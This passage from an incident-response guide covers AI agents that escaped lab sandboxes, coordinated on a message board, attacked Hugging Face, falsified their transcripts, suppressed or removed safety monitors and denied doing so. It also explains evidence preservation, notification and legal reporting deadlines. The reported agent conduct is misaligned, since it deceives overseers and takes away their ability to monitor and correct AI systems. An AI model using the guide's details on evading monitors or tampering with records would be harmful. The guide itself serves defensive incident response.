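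### Later restarts

After the attack, OpenAI paused all research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, which makes sense because that work helps decide whether the rest can restart.

Even so, OpenAI had to pause training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 23 October, the company announced that it had resumed training and internal use, this time with no internet access for frontier training, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported.

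This restart came much closer to meeting the first two conditions. The offline environment limits what agents can reach, whatever their motives. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the environment, which is a much better way to learn of weaknesses than hearing about them from another company's security team. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what the models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks.

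The September escape also shows that passing a test once isn't enough. OpenAI had warned in August that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can combine to open an unintended gap. Approval to run a high-risk evaluation should therefore lapse whenever the lab changes the sandbox, the network around it or the model, and the lab should repeat the break-out test before the next large run.

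## Preserving evidence the model may have altered

Containing a model can destroy the evidence of what it did. Shutting down a machine erases its memory, rebuilding a server replaces its files, and deleting every copy of a checkpoint leaves nothing to test. The agents may also have altered some of the evidence. The evidence lead has to save records before they disappear and work out which of them the agents could have changed.

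### What to keep

The table lists the evidence roughly in order of how soon it disappears. The times are typical, but a lab's settings can make them much shorter or longer.

| Evidence | What to save | How quickly it can vanish |
|---|---|---|
| Machine memory | Running programs and open connections | Seconds: a shutdown erases it |
| Transcripts | Every action and result, with its time, and the chain of thought | Minutes: a reset can erase recent history |
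| Storage images | Full copies of the disks and shared stores that agents could reach | Hours: a rebuild overwrites them |
| Prompts and settings | Instructions, tools, software versions, and which safeguards were off | Hours to days: the next edit replaces them |
| Staff decisions | The commander's log, chat messages, and who knew what at the time | Days: chats delete themselves and memories fade |
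| Monitoring output | The monitor's raw findings as well as its alerts | Days to weeks, but none exists if an agent has switched the monitor off |
| Weights and checkpoints | The exact checkpoint each agent ran on, earlier checkpoints and derivative models | Days to months: training software deletes old checkpoints to save space |
| Network and identity logs | Connections, logins, and credentials issued and used | Weeks to months: the lab's retention period ends |
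| Training data | Tasks, rewards and transcripts from training | Months: teams replace old tasks |

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006) recommends collecting the most short-lived data first. On a running computer, that means network connections, then login sessions, then the contents of memory.

A lab has to keep its logs for much longer than an incident lasts. OpenAI traced the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to 20 April, 90 days before the alert of 19 July. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost everything from before 19 June, including the first message on the board and the first internet access. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. A lab should probably keep network and identity logs for at least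 a year. Training transcripts take up more space but are also worth keeping, since OpenAI searched millions of past runs to learn how the July behaviour had developed.

The evidence lead should save whole sets of records and let investigators choose what to examine. METR's investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for runs that had used the message board. Greenblatt reports that the additional data led to significant revisions.

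Those transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against exact timestamps for 20 actions. A lab can avoid this problem by timestamping every action from a clock that agents can't change. Otherwise, investigators will struggle to match a transcript with a network log.

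Customers also hold useful records. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, advises them to save request and response identifiers, tool calls and application records after an automatic stop.

### Custody, hashes and write-once storage

Chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. NIST's guide recommends logging everyone who handles the evidence, storing it securely, working only on copies, and verifying that the copies match the original.

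Investigators verify a copy with a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. A common type, SHA-256, is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. Changing even one character in the file produces a completely different hash. If a file has the same hash a month later, its contents are almost certainly unchanged.

Write-once storage accepts new records but refuses to change or delete them for a fixed period, even for an administrator. Systems should send their logs there automatically as they create them. The storage needs its own account, which no research credential can open, because someone who controls the account may be able to make the records unreadable by destroying the encryption keys. On 19 July, agents obtained access to the services that managed OpenAI's cloud identities and stored secrets, so a separate account is a reasonable precaution.

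Neither method shows that a record was accurate when the lab saved it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. A hash calculated on 20 July would show only whether the copy had changed since then.

A custody log for a misbehaviour incident therefore needs a column that ordinary logs lack, to record whether the agents could have changed each item before anyone collected it. The entries below are invented, and their hashes are shortened.

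| Item | Collected (UTC) | Description | Hash | Could agents have changed it? | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-01 | 14:06, A. Osei | Network logs for 1–14 March | 9f3a61… | No: in write-once storage from the start | 14:40: copy to B. Lind, hash matched |
| E-02 | 14:31, A. Osei | Disk image of the package server | 41d07b… | Yes: agents had administrator rights from 11:20 | Original sealed; copy to B. Lind at 15:10 |
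| E-03 | 14:48, C. Ruiz | Transcripts of 400 runs | c85e02… | Possibly: investigators must check them against E-01 | Copy to B. Lind at 15:12 |
| E-04 | 16:20, B. Lind | An agent's answer when asked whether it had used the internet | 7b10fd… | Yes: the agent wrote it | 16:55: E-01 contradicts the answer |

The log should contain only what people found, with theories kept in a separate document. "Agents had administrator rights from 11:20" is an observation that someone can check, whereas "Agents tried to hide the attack" is an interpretation that investigators may reject a week later.

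### Falsified transcripts

METR's investigators found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they evaluated (about 7%) partly misrepresented what the agent had done. All the cases they found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the agents had to take preparatory steps that the transcripts did record.

The true figure is probably higher, because the software that searched for falsification missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the message board. At least 20% of agents clearly considered tampering, or around half under a looser definition, but far fewer succeeded.

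More skillful falsification would also have been harder to find. Greenblatt argues that if agents had progressed from simple tests to tampering that hid all its traces, some cases in between should have turned up, and none did. This is a good argument for the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July, but agents took over more of OpenAI's systems after that.

OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, which seems to conflict with METR's account. The two statements may refer to different records, or OpenAI may mean that agents never edited a log after the system had written it. An unedited log can still be false, because logging software records whatever information it receives, including false information from a source that agents control.

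Investigators have to check a transcript against records the model could not write, such as logs from network equipment, the service that issues credentials, and other companies' systems. A second transcript can't confirm the first, even if the two agree, because agents could have falsified both.

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face's responders recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. According to an account quoted by Schneier on Security, the responders matched these against Hugging Face's own platform logs and sorted the roughly 17,600 recovered actions into about 6,280 groups. The agents also had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so they may have been able to alter the platform logs, but falsifying both sets consistently would have been much harder than falsifying one.

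Investigators can also start the same check from the outside record. METR's investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated from this that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the run, often because the agent's container had been reset.

If investigators check 300 random actions and find a matching outside record for each, the share of false entries is probably below 1%, by the same rule that applies to clean test runs. But agents have the most reason to falsify entries about actions that would get them into trouble, so investigators should also check every action that an important conclusion depends on.

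Transcripts remain valuable because outside records seldom show why an agent acted as it did. Hugging Face, which did not have the agents' chains of thought, concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigators read the chains of thought and found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the scorer worked.

### When an agent denies what it did

Responders will ask an agent what it did, and they need to check its answer. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two cases from October 2026 that show why. In both, the agent was doing routine engineering work inside OpenAI.

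In the first case, a researcher told an agent not to post on the company's chat service while searching it. The agent eventually treated this as a reason to suppress safety alerts. The safety monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but omitted that it had suppressed the alerts. Investigators could still learn what the monitor had found because its records were separate from its alerts.

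In the second case, an agent removed a monitor while moving a program to a new system, although another agent had told it never to. It also replaced the automated test that required monitoring. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI discovered this on 6 October and has no "satisfying explanation" for the agents' behaviour.

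The denial was false, but it is unclear whether the agent intended to deceive. The agent had given part of the job to a subagent and may have kept a poor account of the work. Responders don't need to settle this before they act. They can write down the exact question and answer, then look for independent evidence, as they would with a witness's testimony. In this case, comparing the program before and after the change would have exposed the false answer, but running the test would not have, because the agent had rewritten it.

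A new agent running on the same weights doesn't remember the earlier run, so its explanation of that run is a guess about what a similar agent might have done. Responders who want the original agent's account have to continue from its saved transcript, on an isolated machine, and even then the agent may invent a reason.

OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent started new work with monitoring turned off for that work. An empty monitoring record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened. The investigation lead should compare the list of jobs that ran with the list of jobs that reported to the monitor, and treat any difference as possibly part of the incident.

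### Stopping quickly without losing the evidence

Forensic specialists often want to copy a machine's memory before anyone turns it off, while the operations lead wants the agents stopped immediately. The lab can avoid most of this conflict by continuously sending its logs to write-once storage, because a sudden stop then loses only what was in memory and the last few seconds of records.

Freezing the machines solves much of the remaining problem. Most agents run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. Software can freeze a virtual machine, stopping its programs but keeping its memory intact for responders to copy.

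The lab should freeze the machines before copying their memory. Suppose 400 agents each have 16 gigabytes of memory, and the lab can copy one gigabyte a second. Copying everything would take about 1 hour 47 minutes. At the rate Hugging Face recorded in July, agents left running during that time would take about 290 more actions. If the lab can't keep all the machines frozen that long, it can copy 20 of them in under six minutes and shut the rest down.

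The lab should decide beforehand how much evidence it will give up in each situation. These rules are one possibility:

| Situation | What responders do | Evidence they may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are still inside their sandboxes | Cut the network, freeze the machines, copy them, then shut down | Open connections |
| Agents have reached other internal systems | Freeze everything at once and copy it afterwards | Open connections, and some memory if machines fail |
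| Agents are acting on outside systems, copying out weights or altering records | Use the fastest stop available and copy whatever survives | All memory and the latest part of each transcript |
| Agents control the software that would freeze them | Disconnect or power off the physical machines | All memory and any logs not yet sent elsewhere |

The evidence lead can delay a wipe, a rebuild or a deletion, subject to the commander's decision, but can never delay a stop.

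Preserving evidence doesn't have to slow recovery much. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage before rebuilding the service, and the replacement was online less than five and a half hours after responders opened the incident. On 19 and 20 July, it arranged to preserve and then remove files that agents had left in public view on an outside service. The preserved copies contained the credentials that led OpenAI to Hugging Face.

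Responders have to be just as careful with weights. OpenAI moved the suspected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies it could find from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Before deleting the other copies, an evidence lead should check that the preserved one is complete and still runs. The log should contain the hash of the unencrypted weights, because encrypting them with a new key changes the hash of the stored file.

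A lab can also restrict access to the preserved checkpoint too tightly. METR's investigators could not question the main model involved in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. That was sensible during containment, but researchers will eventually need the model for experiments on the cause. A lab can prepare an isolated machine where a small team may run the checkpoint, with two people approving each session.

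### Using AI to read the evidence

Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's observation that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". METR's investigators had the same problem on a larger scale. Many of their 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the units of text a model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 325,000 hours, or more than 160 working years, to read them all.

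The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. This was roughly $300 per transcript, although the agents analysed much of the material more than once. The rate limit was as important as the credits. OpenAI raised it from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which would cut one pass through the transcripts from over two and a half hours to about 16 minutes, assuming an average of five million tokens per transcript.

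The analysis agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could but had to defer to the agents on much of the analysis.

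A lab can measure this unreliability before it depends on the results. Suppose it plants 50 falsified entries in copies of ordinary transcripts and the analysis model finds 40. If the same model then finds 96 real cases, the true number is probably closer to 120. This assumes the real cases are no harder to find than the planted ones, which is optimistic if agents were trying to hide them.

### Why the suspect shouldn't examine its own case

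GPT-5.6 Sol was helping to investigate an attack in which it accounted for about 5% of the agents. Greenblatt could not rule out that it had lied or deliberately misled the investigators, and noted that reading the transcripts might have made it more inclined to collude with other agents. The investigators noticed no specific lies but were not confident they would have detected any.

A suspect model can mislead investigators even if it doesn't mean to. The analysis agents often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem,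 because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

The suspected model may still be useful to investigators because it may be the most capable one available and may understand the abbreviations and habits of agents like itself better than any other model. Investigators could reasonably let a related model translate obscure messages, as long as people or an unrelated model check the translation. The related model should not choose which transcripts people read, judge how serious an action was or write the findings.

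Hugging Face investigated its break-in with a model that was not involved in the attack. The company had detected the break-in from a pattern in security signals that its software had sorted using AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that responders first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Responders then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers.

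GLM-5.2 helped reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It also deciphered most of the material that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face says that the work took hours instead of days, and that none of the attackers' data or the credentials in it left its systems. At the time, Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack, and it has not named the commercial models it tried first. If one of them came from OpenAI, Hugging Face could easily have asked a model related to the one under investigation to examine the evidence.

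METR's investigators also ran into safeguards at first, until OpenAI gave them access without the filters for hacking-related content. A lab should arrange this access in advance, along with enough computing power for its replacement model and a budget the commander can spend without further approval. Analysis models should work offline on read-only copies, since text written by the suspected agents may contain instructions that influence them.

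### Legal holds and privilege

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything that may be relevant to a legal dispute. The legal adviser should issue one as soon as the commander declares a Level 3 or 4 incident. American courts can penalize a company that expects a lawsuit but fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records. The hold must cover automatic deletion as well as deletion by people, and it must include the out-of-band channel, which responders may have chosen partly because its messages disappear.

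Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice. American law also gives some protection to documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a lab can't keep a network log out of court by sending it to a lawyer.

Hiring investigators through lawyers doesn't guarantee protection from disclosure either. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security company's report, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the work. The bank already had a contract with the company for similar services, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The retailer Target had more success protecting its material after its 2013 breach because it ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers.

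Two tracks would suit a lab as well. OpenAI says CrowdStrike and other outside experts were retained "to assist counsel", while METR's investigators worked under an agreement that let them publish. The responders' log, the evidence and the technical timeline belong on the ordinary track, where everyone who needs them can use them, and lawyers' advice about liability belongs on the other. If every note has to go through a lawyer, responders will write fewer notes, and the commander will have less information.

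### Who may see the records, and which models may not

Incident records can contain working attacks, credentials that nobody has revoked yet, and a victim's private data. Only named investigators should therefore be able to open them, and the storage system should log every access. Members of the affected project can answer questions without access to the whole collection. The lab should keep a victim's data separate and ask the victim before passing it to anyone else, including an outside reviewer.

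The records also have to stay out of training data, because a model trained on them could learn which attempts to falsify records worked and what investigators looked for. The lab should keep the evidence in storage that its training systems can't read, and put a unique marker string in every document so that filters can find stray copies. Summaries, chat messages and drill scenarios based on the incident need the same marker, because people copy them more freely than the originals.

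Some exceptions are legitimate, such as using incident transcripts to train a monitor or to teach a model not to repeat the behaviour. Researchers should make a separate request that names the records and the model, and someone outside the project should approve it. The lab should also keep some incidents out of all training so that it can later test whether the monitor recognizes behaviour it hasn't seen.

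## Who is told what, and when

Once a lab has stopped a model and begun saving the evidence, it has to tell people what happened. Its responders need to share facts quickly, even though agents may be able to read their messages. Organizations the agents attacked need a warning long before the lab can explain the cause.

### Talking when agents may be reading

The suspected model may have been given access to the company's messages and video calls, since many offices connect AI assistants to them to summarize discussions or take notes. From Level 2 upwards, responders should assume that the model can read the company's ordinary channels until they have evidence that it can't.

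A lab could set up its out-of-band channel by giving everyone on the rota a printed list of numbers and a phone that has an outside provider's messaging app and has never used the company login. The phones should use a public mobile network, since Facebook's emergency network failed along with its main one in 2021. Nobody should connect an AI assistant to the channel.

Responders also need a way to confirm each other's identity, because an agent that has read enough messages can imitate a colleague. Before anyone restarts a model or restores access, they should call the printed number of the person who gave the order. An order to stop something doesn't need this check, because a mistaken stop usually does far less harm than a mistaken restart.

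The first responder should stop the runs before moving the conversation to a new channel, since moving ten people may take ten minutes. On the old channel, the commander can post one short, true message, such as "Engineers are investigating a service problem. We will post the next update at 15:00."

The planning lead keeps a single decision log, stored where agents can't reach it. These illustrative entries come from an invented incident on Monday 1 March 2027:

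| Time (UTC) | Decision | Known | Not known | Look again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:05 | Treat the weights as possibly stolen | Agents sent 1.1 terabytes to an outside server overnight | What the data was | 12:00 |
| 11:20 | Warn the hosting company | Its address is in the network logs | Whether agents control the server | When it replies |
| 11:40 | Don't write to customers yet | Logs from the first cluster show no contact with customer systems | What the second cluster's logs show | 15:00 |

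Decisions to wait belong in the log too, because people rarely remember making them. The log also helps the lab prove when it learned each fact, which is when some legal deadlines start.

Updates should go out at fixed times, even if nothing has changed. For example, responders could get one every 30 minutes, executives every two hours and all staff twice a day. Without a timetable, people ask the commander directly. If 20 managers each ask one three-minute question an hour, the commander has no time left for anything else.

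### Finding the person who knows

Keeping an incident secret also keeps it from people who may know something the responders need. At OpenAI, for example, one team saw the message board in late May, but word of this never reached the leaders of the July response. A lab can limit who reads the evidence and still let everyone contribute to it.

The best way to gather information without revealing much about the investigation is to ask many people a narrow question, such as "Since January, have you seen an agent write to storage it doesn't own?" While agents are still running, responders should ask by phone. Four callers can reach 40 team leaders in 50 minutes if each call takes five minutes. Once the agents have stopped, the planning lead can send the question to the whole company.

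A question sent to thousands of employees may reach a reporter the same day. The commander should accept this risk and have a public statement ready. The strongest reason for secrecy is that the agents might react, and that reason mostly disappears once they stop. The remaining reasons, such as a victim's privacy or an unfixed flaw, justify withholding particular details.

Some people with useful facts will be embarrassed that they didn't speak up earlier. The written promise that protects people who stop work by mistake should also cover those who come forward late.

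### The order for outsiders

The targets below are illustrative. They run from the moment the lab reasonably suspects that its agents were involved.

| Who | What they need first | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Affected organizations, and the makers of any product with a newly found flaw | Times, accounts and addresses involved; credentials to revoke; records to save; a named contact | 2 hours |
| Governments | What happened, whether it is continuing, and who else may be at risk | 24 hours, or sooner if lives are at risk |
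| Customers | Whether the model they use is involved, what will stop working and what to check | Just before the public |
| The public | Facts, unknowns and the time of the next update | 48 hours |

The lab should tell affected organizations first, because they can still limit the damage and their logs may soon expire. It shouldn't wait until it can explain why its agents acted as they did. The first call can be as tentative as "We think our agents may have used this password on your system on Sunday night."

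The order of notification should change if the lab can't identify the organizations at risk, because a public warning may then be the only way to reach them. When the victim is a government agency, the lab should contact both the agency and the national cybersecurity authority, in case the message doesn't reach the right people at one of them.

### Legal deadlines

California and New York have each passed a law requiring developers to report certain incidents. In Europe, developers can sign a voluntary code as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The table summarizes AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the California law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

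| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Main deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
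| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| A model deceives its developer | Reportable if it does so to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as California | Not a trigger by itself |
| Weights leave the lab | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results | Same as California | Reportable within 5 days, including when the model takes its own weights |
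| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks while unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could therefore copy itself out of a lab without either state requiring a report, provided nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer in the way the laws describe. The EU code is much stricter about model weights, and counts unauthorized access to them in secure storage as a reportable incident even if they are never taken out.

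New York's law used to be stricter too. The version signed in December 2025 covered the escape of a model's weights if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. A replacement with changes the governor had negotiated with lawmakers became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. It matched the triggers to California's but kept the 72-hour deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a legal briefing on the final version, still gives California's deadline as 15 days. For Europe, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the same deadlines as the code.

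The rule on deception leaves a lot of room for argument. The exception for tests wouldn't cover the OpenAI agent that removed a monitor and then denied it, because the agent was doing ordinary work. But a lawyer could argue that the false answer was a mistake, or that the risk of catastrophe didn't materially increase. A lab should decide beforehand who judges whether the rule applies, and should choose someone outside the project whose model is involved.

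The state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a capable model trained more efficiently could fall outside both. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

None of the three texts sets a deadline for notifying the organization the agents attacked. Privacy laws or contracts may require notice, but otherwise the lab has to set its own rule.

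### One incident, three deadlines

In the invented incident of 1 March, responders suspected by 11:05 on Monday that agents had copied out the weights. Suppose that at 15:00 on Tuesday investigators also find that the agents blocked monitoring alerts and told an engineer that monitoring was working. They conclude that this materially increases catastrophic risk.

- **EU:** The deadline is Saturday 6 March, five days after responders first suspected the theft.
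- **New York:** The theft alone isn't reportable because nobody was hurt. The deception is, so the lab has until 15:00 on Friday 5 March.
- **California:** The deception is reportable here too, by Wednesday 17 March.

If investigators had found no deception, only the EU deadline would apply. If they discovered at 10:00 on Wednesday that the stolen copy was interfering with hospital equipment and putting patients in imminent danger, both states would require the lab to warn a suitable authority by 10:00 on Thursday.

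The simplest policy is to send all three reports by the earliest deadline. The states ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The EU's initial report also covers the harm, the chain of events and the response, but the root cause can come later. A developer can mark information as missing. According to act legal, the duty is "to report what is known".

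### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

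By 31 December 2026, each company should:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance. The controls should help ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

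That wording describes the attack on Hugging Face fairly well, but none of the five dated commitments requires a company to tell anyone about such an incident. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. The accord could still improve reporting if a company lets its auditor compare the incidents in its records with the notices it sent. An auditor who finds an incident with no notice can ask who decided not to send one, which the decision log should show.

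### Three disclosures compared

About a day after the alert of 19 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible for the July attack. It told the public on 21 July. This was fast for a company that was still shutting down the models involved, but OpenAI had little choice. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so it might well have identified OpenAI on its own.

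Notification took much longer in the Australian case. On 18 June an OpenAI model entered a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That was 84 days after the access. OpenAI had said on 28 July that it was finding other cases of unauthorized access and would keep notifying the owners of the services, but it took another 44 days to notify Services Australia.

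The 84 days may include both a delay before OpenAI noticed the access, which would be a monitoring failure, and a delay in reporting it afterward, which would be a notification failure. A lab should publish the date it discovered an event along with the date the event happened, so that outsiders can tell the two delays apart.

The delay may also have made the facts harder to establish. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. Forensic investigators were still examining that claim when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the two accounts. Neither side has found evidence that the model reached personal records. Server logs could help settle the disagreement, but an agency that kept its logs for 60 days would have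 lost those from 18 June by mid-August.

Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the disclosure was too slow, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Hollingworth also reported that three other government systems may have been compromised. This is another reason to warn a government early, since it can check systems the lab doesn't know about. But OpenAI wasn't responsible for all the delay. Albanese spoke publicly about the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the notice, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays within the government. A lab should ask for confirmation that someone with authority has read its warning, and call again if none arrives within a few hours.

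OpenAI has also published incidents in batches. Fortune reported that it had released 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June and so at least three and a half months old. Few companies volunteer so much about their own failures, and the batches help researchers and other labs find patterns. But they come too late to help a victim revoke a password, so a lab should notify each affected organization individually before publishing a batch.

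Readers also can't tell much from the number of published cases about how many a company left out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had made only 27 public. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public has heard about at most a third. Some of the rest may have been trivial. OpenAI could show what it left out by publishing the total, its criteria for choosing cases and one line about each omitted case.

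### Publishing before everything is known

An early statement should give the facts, the main unknowns and the time of the next update. For the invented incident, the lab might publish this on Tuesday evening:

> On 1 March we stopped all use of an unreleased model after agents running on it sent about 1.1 terabytes of data to a server outside the company. The hosting company has disconnected the server. We don't yet know whether the data included the model's weights or whether anyone copied it. We found no contact with customer systems in the logs from one of our two computing clusters, and we are still checking the logs from the other. We will publish an update at 18:00 UTC on 3 March.

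The statement lists the logs the lab has checked, because a more reassuring line such as "We have found no evidence of customer impact" could mean only that nobody had looked. It leaves out the agents' motives, which responders can rarely establish in two days.

OpenAI got much of this right in its first post about Hugging Face. It called its findings preliminary, promised a technical report in the coming weeks and later added dated updates at the top. But it also wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test, and METR's investigators later revised that explanation. If OpenAI had introduced the explanation with "our current theory is", the wording would have needed no defence afterwards.

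The post also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, but according to California's complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. Both accounts are partly true, since OpenAI found the misuse of its own systems but learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. Explaining this in two extra sentences in July could have prevented the confusion.

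When a statement turns out to be wrong, the lab should put a dated correction beside the original claim and explain the error. A correction might read: "Correction, 3 March: We wrote yesterday that agents used one outside server. They used three. We had searched the logs of only one cluster." Updates at the top of a page are easy to find, but readers may not realize which sentences below are out of date. Updates can also omit the fact that needs correcting. OpenAI's update of 29 July, for example, doesn't mention that the company shut down another checkpoint that day.

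### Lawyers' reasons for silence

Lawyers have good reasons to worry about early statements. Anything a company publishes can become evidence against it, and a confident mistake can look like deception. Police may want to keep some details secret, and describing an unfixed flaw can help attackers.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives these worries some support. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. He cited OpenAI's own disclosure that AI agents inside the company had suppressed and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs may conclude they should publish less. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that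 it has been transparent about its incidents.

But much of the case concerns what OpenAI allegedly hid or overstated. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators full details of its known incidents and of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". No court has tested these allegations yet, but if they hold up, withholding information will have hurt OpenAI more than disclosing it did.

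The possible penalties also depend on how a court counts violations. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The maximum total would be $400,000 if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million users who had relied on a misleading statement. Both counts are invented, but the difference suggests that a lab should worry more about a reassuring claim that millions of people read than about a frank notice to one victim.

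Reporting laws reduce some of the risk of speaking early. California and New York prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. Under the EU code, a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". None of this prevents a lawsuit, but it makes a careful early report safer than many executives probably assume. Failing to report can cost up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

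A lab can handle legal objections much as it handles alerts, by making disclosure the default. The legal adviser gets one hour to review a public statement. To hold back a sentence for longer, the adviser has to identify it in writing, explain the problem, and say when the objection expires. The rest of the statement goes out on time. Notices to affected organizations shouldn't wait for this review, so lawyers should approve a template in advance.

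### Protection for whistleblowers

If managers decide to keep an incident quiet, an employee may be the only person who can report it. California's SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency and reporting rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate.

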